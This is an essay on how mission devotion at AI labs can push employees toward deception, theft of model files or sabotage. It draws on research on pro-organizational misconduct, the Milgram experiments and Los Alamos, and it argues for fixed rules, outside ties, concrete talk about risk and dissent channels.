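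Loyalty may also matter less than self-interest. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, Steele, Rees and Berry (2024) found that factors connected with helping the employer had an average correlation of .09 with wrongdoing, while factors connected with helping oneself averaged .33. They therefore proposed redefining the behavior to allow for both motives. The manager who hid the test result may sincerely have wanted her lab to stay ahead of a reckless competitor, but she probably also owned shares in the lab.

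People who break rules to help their company may also harm it. Li and colleagues pooled 55 studies and found that employees who broke rules this way more often also did more unpaid extra work (*r* = .23) and more things that harm an employer or coworkers (*r* = .23). Most of this research uses questionnaires, some of which ask only what people would be willing to do, so the results mix stated willingness with reported behavior.

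The workplace seems to make a difference. University of Dallas' *Commitment with consequences* describes research that linked employees' commitment to this kind of wrongdoing in companies that stressed rules or competition, but detected no link in companies built on trust and collaboration. AI labs are hard to classify this way because a researcher may work in a friendly team at a company that is racing its competitors.

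Research on charities is more relevant to organizations with a moral mission. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) draws on interviews with 34 staff and volunteers at nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), who described 151 cases of wrongdoing. In 22% of the cases, people thought the cause justified the act, and in 25% they thought their own moral standards outranked outside rules. In 45%, they assumed that good people do not need supervision. The paper attributes 92% of the cases to an "NGO halo", an idealized view of the organization. But the researchers were looking for these patterns and had no comparison group of ordinary companies, where people also excuse themselves and fail to supervise each other.

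*How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, 2025) later introduced a questionnaire to measure the halo and found that the halo was associated with unethical behavior. If the interviews are a fair guide, a lab with a noble mission should worry less about fanatics than about unchecked trust. For example, the release committee might never have asked the manager for the raw test results because everyone knew how much she cared about safety.

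### What Milgram's volunteers believed they were doing

Stanley Milgram thought his volunteers gave electric shocks because they had stopped feeling responsible. In his view, a person who accepts an authority can enter an "agentic state" and become an instrument of someone else's wishes. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead, in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed the research was worthwhile. They call this engaged followership. If they are right, the experiments are more about what people will do for a cause they believe is good than about obedience.

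Part of their evidence comes from what the experimenter said when a volunteer hesitated. Volunteers tended to continue when he said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said they had no other choice. Obedience also varied with how scientific the study seemed. The share of volunteers who gave the maximum shock fell from 65% at Yale to 48% when Milgram used a commercial building in Bridgeport, and to 20% when the person giving instructions had no academic affiliation.

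*Shock Treatment* describes a further test in which observers read about the different versions of the experiment and estimated how strongly each would make volunteers identify with the experimenter or the victim. Volunteers had obeyed more in the versions where observers expected more identification with the experimenter. But nobody had measured what the volunteers felt, and the researchers acknowledge that estimates made decades later are limited evidence.

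*'Happy to have been of service'* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2015) examined what volunteers wrote to Milgram after his obedience experiments. Many were pleased to have taken part, and one encouraged him to continue as long as good could come of it. But by then Milgram had told them that nobody was hurt and had praised their contribution to science, which would have made it easier to feel proud.

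In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) asked 198 postgraduates to choose an insulting adjective for each of 30 groups of people in photographs. The task became more unpleasant as it went on, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. Students who thought they were helping neuroscience completed 22.8 pictures on average before quitting, compared with 18.1 for those who thought they were helping social science, which they regarded as less scientific. A second experiment gave a similar result but a third did not. Birney and colleagues suggest this may be because social science had gained prestige during the COVID-19 pandemic. Insulting people in photographs is also much milder than what Milgram's participants believed they were doing, which was giving electric shocks to a man who was shouting to be let out.

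Interviews that Milgram's staff recorded immediately after the experiments point to a different explanation. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of them, including 46 with volunteers who had given the maximum shock. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that 72% of those 46 said they had not believed the other man was being harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and fewer than 25% mentioned the importance of the experiment.

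Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, reply that the interviewer had put the volunteers on the defensive, so the volunteers explained why they had done nothing wrong instead of praising science. They also argue that trusting the experimenter to prevent harm is a sign of identifying with him. This second argument weakens the theory somewhat, because almost any friendly feeling toward the experimenter could then count as evidence for it.

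Other critics think people obey for reasons unrelated to science. *Doubting the power of prestige* reports a modern version of the experiment in which volunteers obeyed about as much when they thought they were helping with marketing. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), who defend Milgram's explanation, point out that telling volunteers they had no choice broke a promise that they could leave at any time. They also mention an analysis in which, on average, 55% of volunteers went all the way when quitting meant confronting the experimenter, but only 11% did when they could quit without a confrontation.

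Belief in the cause probably explains some of the obedience in Milgram's experiments, but trust in the experimenter and the awkwardness of defying him seem to explain at least as much. All three could also influence people in an AI lab. An engineer might release a model without enough testing because he thinks the mission requires it. He might assume that the safety team would have stopped him if it were dangerous, as several of Milgram's volunteers assumed about the experimenter. Or he might have doubts but not want to contradict his manager in front of ten people. A speech about the company's values would not make it easier to contradict a manager, and it might make engineers more willing to skip testing for the sake of the mission.

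### Los Alamos

American, British and refugee scientists built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico, between 1943 and 1945. They had a strong moral reason for the work. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the scientists had fled Hitler and feared he would get a bomb first.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos from Liverpool in early 1944. As he explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he did not want anyone to use the bomb, but thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, so he asked to leave. Security officers confronted him with a file accusing him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false, and they let him go on the condition that he did not tell his colleagues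 why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience before the bomb was finished. He thought the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity, because people who had worked on the bomb for so long wanted to know if it would explode. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no moral worries and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. This account is his own recollection, published 40 years later.

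Many scientists at Los Alamos may not have known in 1944 that Germany was so far behind in developing an atomic bomb. But they all knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that they had never worked harder than in the period after that. Oppenheimer had offered another reason to finish the bomb at a meeting that the physicist Robert Wilson organized to discuss its effect on civilization. He argued that the countries founding the United Nations needed to know such a weapon existed. This persuaded Wilson, but decades later he said he could not understand why he had not left the project when Germany was defeated.

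Rotblat dropped the plan when the argument for it failed, as a sincere believer in that argument would. His colleagues' new arguments may also have been sincere, since the war with Japan was still killing thousands of people a week. But an organization with a deadline, a huge budget and a fascinating problem can usually find another reason to continue, and its staff will have little time to examine that reason.

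Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project by drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. In July 1945, at the project's Chicago laboratory, he wrote a petition urging President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the United States had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged the physicist Edward Teller from circulating it. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, where it was delayed. Truman probably never saw it, and the Army then classified it.

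Two physicists at Los Alamos gave secrets to the Soviet Union. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a German communist who had fled to Britain and had been spying since 1941. In his 1950 confession, he said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other. He also described dividing his mind into two compartments so that he could be a sincere friend to people he was deceiving.

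Theodore Hall was 19 and one of the youngest scientists at Los Alamos when he contacted Soviet agents during a visit to New York in October 1944. He was on the political left, but the reason he later gave could have appealed to people who were not. He feared that an American monopoly on nuclear weapons would be dangerous, especially if a postwar depression brought extremists to power. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him. In 1997, after the US government had published decoded Soviet messages that identified him, he defended his motives but said he had been immature, far too sure of himself, and mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state.

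| | What he did | Stated reason | Open? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat | Resigned | Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb | With superiors; they forbade him to tell colleagues | Yes; he answered the security officers' accusations |
| Szilard | Petitioned the president | Japan should first have a chance to accept published terms | Yes, as far as secrecy rules allowed | Yes; he signed his name |
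| Hall | Passed secrets to the Soviet Union | An American monopoly would be dangerous | No | No; he spoke only after his exposure |
| Fuchs | Passed secrets to the Soviet Union | He trusted Soviet policy and distrusted the Western Allies | No | Only after investigators suspected him; he then spent nine years in prison |

Hall's reasoning is close to the argument from enormous stakes. He predicted a catastrophe, decided that one secret act would make it less likely, and did not let anyone who disagreed examine the prediction. Some people think he was right, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. Others point out that Stalin tested a bomb earlier than he otherwise would have, and that this may have encouraged him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Nobody can test which view is correct, but if Hall was wrong, he could not take the design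 back.

His case also illustrates the unilateralist's curse. Thousands of people worked on the project, and any one of them could leak the secret if they were confident enough that it was right. Hall and Fuchs each did so without knowing about the other, and Soviet scientists could compare their reports to check that they were genuine.

The Manhattan Project's security officers had a thick file on Rotblat, who asked permission to leave, but failed to catch the spies Fuchs and Hall in time. They also weakened lawful dissent by preventing Rotblat from explaining himself to colleagues who might have agreed and Szilard from taking his case to the public. Better treatment of dissenters would probably not have stopped Fuchs, who was a spy before he arrived. It might have stopped Hall, a worried teenager whose fears about the bomb several senior scientists shared, but there is no record that he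 ever discussed those fears with any of them.

When the journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic for the *New York Times* in 2023, some employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer. The analogy is imperfect, because Los Alamos was a wartime military laboratory set up to build a weapon, while AI labs are private companies whose products are mostly useful. But the labs' leaders defend their work with a similar argument about what would happen if someone else built the technology first.

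### The argument for building first

The labs' argument, assembled from several company documents, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than our rivals.
3. So it is better if we are at the front.
4. So anything that slows us down makes the world less safe.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. OpenAI's 2018 Charter similarly says that the company must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocating for safety would not be enough by itself.

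The companies rarely say outright that all delay is dangerous. Anthropic came closest in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument applies only to pausing alone. OpenAI's Charter even commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to success first, and to assist it, in a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). An employee who concludes that all delay is dangerous has gone further than either company's published position.

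The claim that someone else will build a dangerous technology anyway is partly self-fulfilling. If five companies each continue only because the other four will, each is right about the others, yet all five could stop if they agreed to. Felstead describes this as a race to the bottom, in which companies sincerely committed to safety may still cut corners under commercial pressure. He proposes that labs test each other's models, share incident reports, and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Competition law is one obstacle, since regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back a product as illegal collusion. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what is allowed.

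The labs can reply that no such agreement exists and that one company can't create it by quitting. They also have better evidence about their rivals than the scientists of 1943 had, who overestimated how close Germany was to a bomb. AI companies can see their rivals' progress because the rivals sell their products to the public. But a company that believes the race is the problem should be lobbying hard for an agreement to end it, and outsiders can check whether it is doing so.

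People are poor judges of whether they are more careful than their rivals. If the employees of each of five rival companies believe their own company is the most careful, at least four of the five groups are wrong. Employees of the most careful company are right, but they would have better grounds for their belief if they relied on comparisons by independent testers rather than on their impressions of colleagues they like.

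Building the most capable models has advantages for safety. Researchers need access to these models to study them, and governments give more attention to the companies that build them. But each new leader gives its competitors a reason to speed up. People worried about Google's lead in AI founded OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic. Each founding may have been reasonable, but more companies are now competing. In its constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

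Even someone who accepts the first three steps can reject the fourth. Suppose a careful lab is racing a reckless one. If the reckless lab wins, the chance of disaster is 20%. If the careful lab wins, the chance is 5% with thorough safety tests and 10% without them. Skipping the tests raises the careful lab's chance of winning from 70% to 80%.

The total risk is 9.5% with the tests (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%) and 12% without them (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%), so the lab should do the tests even though they slow it down. Skipping them would be safer only if doing them cut its chance of winning to below about 53%. The numbers are invented, and with different ones speed would be the safer choice. But a lead does not make anyone safer if the lab never uses it for safety work, so the lab has to estimate how much each delay would lower its chance of winning and compare that with how much the delay would improve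 safety.

The manager who hid the test result made no such comparison. She treated a delay that might have lasted three weeks as if it would hand the future to her competitor. If the release committee had known about the problem, it might still have approved the release with extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) allows for this kind of decision. The company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but only after confirming that the risks have changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. Critics reasonably worry that this lets the least careful company lower everyone's standards. Still, a company that follows the procedure exposes its reasoning to criticism, which the manager did not do when she hid the result.

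### What is known about the labs' culture

Researchers have published very little systematic evidence about what AI lab employees believe. The best recent source is an interview study by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited. Of those 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously, and nine were in universities.

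The interviews were about the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work, and one praised leaders for raising such worries themselves and encouraging staff to think about them. By contrast, one PhD student said that a person who brought up the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

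Lab participants also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. If so, this reverse of evaporative cooling would make the labs more convinced than the rest of the field without anyone changing their mind. New employees would hear fewer objections than they had in their old departments, and group polarization could then make their views more extreme.

The study supports the claim that there is a divide, but its account of deep believers is anecdotal. The researchers do not say how many people mentioned deep believers, and nobody measured people's beliefs before they joined a lab. Other explanations also fit the divide. One participant who had worked at a lab said that people inside had watched skeptics' predictions fail year after year. More skeptical participants said that labs exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academic culture may also reward doubt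 too much. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training program in AI safety, so the sample may overrepresent people who take these risks seriously.

The leaders' openness about risk is encouraging, but they can talk about a danger without letting anyone stop a product because of it. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. Customers then couldn't discover whether those systems behave badly, and the labs would lose some of the outside contact that seems to keep groups sane.

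Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* and interviewed nearly three dozen people. Her 2020 article described the company as more secretive and competitive than its public image suggested, and reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they followed its Charter. Such a policy could encourage employees to take the Charter's safety promises seriously, but it could also make them reluctant to say that they no longer believe in the mission.

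Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, gave a friendlier account in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*. He wrote that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing and that more people worked on safety than outsiders might think, mostly on practical problems such as abuse and prompts about self-harm. But he too described great secrecy. He could not tell people in any detail what he was working on, and access to some internal discussions depended on permissions. Labs have good reasons to protect their secrets, as the case of the copied model files shows, but secrecy also means that an employee with a strange new theory about what safety requires has fewer people to discuss it with.

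OpenAI's secrecy has extended to criticism of the company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After her report, the company apologized and released former employees from the agreements. Piper obtained the documents, which makes this better evidence than a personal impression, but they cover only one company and don't show how many people kept quiet because of them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, which a later section covers, has raised similar questions.

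Employees may also stay quiet because they are so well paid. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report from July 2025 that Meta had hired one Apple engineer with a package worth more than $200 million. Most staff earn far less, but many own shares that could become worth millions if their company wins the race. They have a financial reason to believe that winning is good for humanity, though the belief might still be sincere and true.

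In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They complained that the board had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Under the Charter, the directors could have been right, since the company's stated duty was to humanity rather than to itself. The employees may have thought the mission couldn't be achieved without the company, or they may have been loyal to Altman or to one another. They also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Because they had so many reasons to sign, and so many of their colleagues were signing, we can't infer from the letter how many of them had stopped distinguishing OpenAI's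 interests from the world's.

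## Fixed rules, outside ties and how the stakes are talked about

A lab can try to keep its employees' devotion to the mission from crowding out everything else that might stop them from doing harm. Three habits that could help are obeying a few rules that no argument can override, keeping up ties outside the company, and describing danger in concrete terms.

All three are matters of culture, and managers often expect too much of culture. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger to AI. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. An airline's culture may allow a junior pilot to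 overrule a senior one, but the airline's support for the junior pilot depends on whether it has already decided to accept a delay or a lost fare to avoid a crash.

### Rules that no argument can override

A fixed rule blocks the last step of the argument from enormous stakes. An engineer can believe that extinction is near and that taking the model would help prevent it, and still not take the model. An earlier section gave the philosophical case for such rules. They are also useful in a company because they let a colleague refuse to help the engineer without having to out-argue him. She would probably lose the argument if he is cleverer than she is or has spent six months thinking about it.

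The list of fixed rules should be short, and it should forbid acts rather than require results. A person can obey any number of prohibitions at once, if necessary by resigning. But a duty to prevent disaster can conflict with every other rule on the list, and a frightened employee will think it outranks them.

| Ruled out | Including | What an objector can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the board, a release committee or a regulator | Leaving out a result they would want to know | Report the result and argue for release anyway |
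| Taking model files | Copying them to a private drive for safekeeping | Report weak security to the board or a regulator |
| Sabotage | Corrupting training data, or secretly doing bad work | Refuse the task openly |
| Violence | Threats, and helping someone else prepare an attack | Resign, protest, campaign for a law |

*An illustrative list, not any company's policy.*

The rules have to bind the chief executive too. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, notes that Enron's directors waived parts of the energy company's ethics code so that its chief financial officer could profit from deals with the company. A rule is not fixed if directors can suspend it for a colleague, though how much the waiver contributed to Enron's collapse is debatable.

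*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work to compare the influence of individual traits (bad apples), features of the moral issue (bad cases) and the workplace (bad barrels). Merely having a code of conduct, as nearly every large company does, made no detectable difference, but employees made fewer unethical choices where the employer enforced one. They also behaved worse in workplaces where everyone looked out for themselves, and better where people cared about others or took shared rules seriously.

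The result on enforcement came from a few studies, and later work has complicated it. In the laboratory experiment in *Good apples in good barrels* (2020), participants read a code of conduct and could then earn extra money by breaking it. Those who had seen strict enforcement broke it less, but only if they were already fairly conscientious. Those who didn't know how strictly the code was enforced behaved much like those who had seen weak enforcement. An AI lab that punishes violations in complete secrecy may therefore gain little from it.

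Colleagues' behavior can influence employees more than a company's code of conduct does. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions*, asked 374 people about a new manager who is choosing a supplier and receives a gift from a candidate. The researchers varied whether colleagues kept such gifts, whether the code clearly told employees to return them, and whether a violation could lead to dismissal or only to a warning and some training. What colleagues did had the largest effect. When colleagues kept gifts, a clear rule with a serious penalty reduced people's willingness to do the same, but a clear rule with a weak penalty did not. A serious penalty attached to a vague rule could even make people more willing to keep a gift.

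The evidence is mixed on whether a code works without enforcement. A meta-analysis by Schell-Busey found that codes by themselves improved decisions and behavior, as did enforcement and support from top management. *The effectiveness of integrity led anti-corruption interventions* (2022), a review from the anti-corruption research service U4, found little evidence that codes or training lower corruption without robust enforcement. These results may conflict partly because companies differ in what they do with a code after writing it. *Toward Effective Codes* (2011) examined a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into their work. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32% of the unethical behavior that employees had observed.

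A lab will find its rules hardest to enforce when a violation helped the company. Suppose it fires an engineer who copied model files but promotes a manager who hid a test result from the release committee, because her product sold well. Other employees will conclude that the real rule is against hurting the company, and that they may deceive the committee if the product succeeds.

Kroll and colleagues argue that a right to raise concerns achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. Otherwise, people argue over the same question every time, usually with a deadline approaching. Their example is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep large websites running at companies such as Google. The budget is the amount of failure that leaders will accept from a service. Once the service has used it up, the engineers can delay new features.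 Leaders can often overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. A lab could similarly agree not to release a model that fails a particular safety test unless the board records its reasons for an exception.

Making a test decisive gives people more reason to hide a failure, so this rule depends on the rule against deception. Fixed rules may also one day forbid the right act, and managers may stretch a ban on taking model files to cover an employee who takes a memo to a regulator. The evidence on fixed rules concerns gifts, small-scale cheating and ordinary corporate crime, and nobody has tested whether a code would stop someone who expects the world to end in five years and doesn't much care about being fired. Rules probably have more influence on the people whose help or silence such a person needs.

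### Ties outside the lab

Those people will be less help if they all live with him and talk to nobody else. Outside ties should weaken group polarization, because an engineer who has them hears arguments her colleagues never make. They also make it easier to quit, since she would still have friends after leaving.

Brennan ends the article on rationalist groups with advice for people who worry about joining a bad one. They should keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and belong to several social groups. Before believing something because everyone around them does, they should check the argument themselves or ask an outsider whom nobody in the group introduced. They should trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that hurting people is permitted or that nothing else matters. They should be careful about joining a demanding group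 if they have nowhere else to go. Friends of someone whose group is going wrong should stay in touch and talk about ordinary things, without attacking the group or making the person defend it.

An employer shouldn't choose its employees' friends, but it can follow much of this advice by not providing certain things, such as staff housing. It can pay for outside therapists who report nothing back, and keep managers from acting as counselors to the people they supervise. A short, precise list of what is secret would leave employees free to discuss everything else, including their fears. The lab could also invite critics to speak and give them time to reply, since people who read their critics only to mock them can remain isolated.

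A company can make it easier for employees to leave mostly by changing their contracts. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 worth of shares a year. If the company hands over the shares once a year, she can lose almost all of that by resigning a week too early. If it hands them over monthly, she loses at most $25,000. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, which many American technology companies use, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. A long notice period would give her more time to find a sponsor.

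The drawback of these measures is that when leaving is easy, the people with the most doubts may go first, and this evaporative cooling will leave the rest more extreme. Making it harder to leave is a poor remedy, because people who can't afford to lose their jobs rarely speak up. The lab can instead have someone from outside the team ask departing employees why they are leaving, and watch for teams that keep losing their skeptics.

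Brennan's advice rests mainly on ten interviews, so it would be useful to compare it with evaluations of programs that try to draw people away from violent extremism. *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?* (Maiberg, 2026) summarizes current thinking that such programs should help clients build new networks outside the extremist group, question beliefs that justify violence, and meet their personal needs in nonviolent ways. This is close to what Brennan recommends.

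But hardly anyone has measured whether the programs work. In *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence on programs that give each client an individual plan. They found 47 relevant studies, most of them about how staff carried out the work, and none tested the programs' effects rigorously enough for the review to use. A second review by Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2025), *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, covered programs for people aged 19 and under. Only one of its 29 studies qualified as a test of effectiveness.

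That study, by Kolbe, compared at-risk young people in a group program in an East African city with others who also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent extremist group were about 82% lower for those with the extra support, but the margin of error was very wide, from 10% to 96% lower, and the reviewers judged the study to have a serious risk of bias. They concluded that they could not say whether such programs work, but added that this is no reason to assume they fail. *Protocol* (Valdebenito and Eisner, 2025) is a published plan for a broader analysis that would compare different kinds of prevention.

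Maiberg writes more bluntly that there is no evidence these programs work and that well-meant ones can make matters worse. Only about half of the people who run them assess clients' progress with standard tools or fixed criteria. So although Brennan and the program designers agree about outside ties, neither has shown that these ties prevent harm. The programs' clients are also very different from AI researchers. The best argument for outside ties is that they do little harm if the theory is wrong, since an engineer who was never at risk can still benefit from joining a choir.

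In 17 studies covered by the 2024 review, too much emphasis on the client's dangerousness made the work harder. Similarly, a manager who approaches an isolated employee mainly as a threat will probably learn less about what is wrong.

### How people talk about the stakes

Brennan argues that the enormous stakes of AI can make people grandiose. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said the stakes gave people a story in which they mattered and were justified in doing strange things. Leverage's researchers and the Zizians both felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived. Early rationalist writing, notably Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, encouraged this by celebrating the lone hero, but most real work on preventing a catastrophe is paperwork and small changes to code.

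Heroic language gives people who want to matter a reason to do something drastic, and it makes the boldest member of a group look like the most committed. It also makes decisions seem more important than they are. The manager who hid a test result told herself that a delay would hand the future to a reckless competitor. If her company had required her to write down what a delay would do, she might have written: "We would ship three weeks late. Our competitor would probably release first, and we might lose two large customers. I don't know whether this would change how carefully either company tests its next model." This version leaves out humanity's future because she had no particular reason to think three weeks would affect it. If she had such a reason, she could add it for the committee to examine.

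When someone uses the stakes to justify a decision, a lab could ask them to describe what could go wrong and by what steps, how likely it is, how much the proposed action would help, and what its downsides would be.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned against grandiose language in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that he dislikes hearing AI figures talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and that it is dangerous to think of companies as shaping the world alone or of technical goals in religious terms. In the same essay, he also predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He may be right, but an employee who believes this will find it hard to think of her work as an ordinary job.

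Labs could also start with recruitment. Brennan asks the rationalist community to be realistic about who will get a job in AI safety, and to stop acting as if the lives of people who don't get one are pointless. A lab that tells thousands of applicants that its work is the most important in history, and then rejects nearly all of them, will leave some of them feeling useless, and a few may look for another way to matter.

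Kroll and colleagues go much further and reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself. They think it distracts people from the real causes of accidents, which are rushed work, bad incentives and managers who don't want to hear about problems. They also treat talk of an "AI race" as a symptom of a permanent rush. They are right that a lab can neglect ordinary safety while worrying about extinction. But employees who sincerely expect extinction will still expect it if their employer prefers the word "incident", and they will talk about it only with people who agree with them.

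Concrete language is useful mainly because other people can check it. There is little evidence that changing the language would make anyone less extreme. In the framing experiments described earlier, practical arguments slightly lowered moral conviction but did not make people more generous toward opponents.

The strongest objection is that calm language can hide danger. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers prepared a slide about the possible damage, and its title suggested that their test data erred on the side of caution. Near the bottom, the slide listed the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators criticized the slide for obscuring how little the engineers knew.

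Euphemism is also one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement, so a lab that trained its staff to sound moderate could make wrongdoing easier. Kroll and colleagues mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". They also describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could endanger the bank, and then changed its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses connected with rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

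So a lab should ask for detail rather than a mild tone. An employee who thinks a model could help someone kill a million people should say exactly that and explain how. A more concrete title, such as "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we have tested," would have made the Columbia slide more alarming.

Even a precise warning may fail. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, engineers warned repeatedly that the cold was outside the range the rockets were designed for, but managers at NASA and its contractor went ahead. If the managers had agreed months earlier never to launch below a certain temperature, the engineers would only have had to show that the temperature was below that limit.

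### A team that shares a house

Suppose eight people at an AI lab test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. Their work is secret for good reason. Rents are high, so five of them share a house. They eat together, two are dating, and one, who once trained as a counselor, helps the others when they panic about extinction. The housemates have started holding planning meetings at home. One of the three who live elsewhere tells the team's manager that the five are planning something and won't say what.

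Colleagues often share houses and fall in love, and most of this is ordinary. But at Leverage, where living together had seemed a sensible way to save money, researchers came to depend on the organization for almost everything.

The manager could split up the team and demand to see everyone's messages. If the housemates already believe the company can't be trusted, this would confirm their belief. It might also be illegal, since American law protects most employees who meet privately to discuss their working conditions.

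She starts with what is the company's business. She moves planning for the team's work back to the office, where all eight members can attend, and a biologist from outside the team who has permission to see the results joins them each week. She arranges for an outside therapist. The lab offers an interest-free loan for a rental deposit to any employee who wants to move, without asking why. She reminds the whole team of the four fixed rules and of what they may do without her permission, including going to a regulator.

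She still doesn't know what the housemates are planning. They may intend to tell a regulator that the company has ignored their test results. The rules allow this, and she has no right to stop it. The visiting biologist may even improve their report by finding a mistake in it. Or they may intend to copy the model because they believe the company is about to make it dangerous. In that case, any of the five can refuse by pointing to the rule, and a housemate who refuses can now afford to move out.

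Her measures slow the team down, and they depend on at least one housemate having doubts. They could also look like retaliation, particularly if the plan was to report the company and the housemates guess who spoke to her. The lab could have avoided some of this by giving every secret team an outside member from its first day, before anyone had complained.

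## Dissent channels, whistleblower protection and outside reviewers

The five housemates are more likely to copy the model instead of writing to a regulator if they think nobody would read their report, or that the company would find out and fire them. Either expectation makes them more likely to believe that only drastic action is left.

The earlier arithmetic about sabotage shows how much that belief matters. Suppose one housemate thinks that copying the model has a 30% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe and a 25% chance of raising it by the same amount, a net advantage of five points. She thinks a report to a regulator has only a 10% chance of lowering the risk, but just a 2% chance of raising it, a net advantage of eight points. By her own estimates she should write the report, although she thinks it is only a third as likely to work. If she then hears that the regulator ignores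 such reports, and she lowers her 10% estimate to 3%, the report's advantage falls to one point and copying the model comes out ahead, even though her moral views haven't changed.

A report also puts her reasoning in front of someone who doesn't share it. An official or a board member may know that the company has already fixed the problem, or find it is worse than she thought.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer lawful routes when they have them. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said that more than three-quarters of the insiders who had won its whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns inside the company. A company that handles internal reports well can therefore probably avoid some reports to regulators. But these insiders went on to a regulator, not to theft or sabotage. Kirchner and Moreno-Gama both had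 lawful outlets, and nobody seems to have tested whether a good channel prevents drastic acts.

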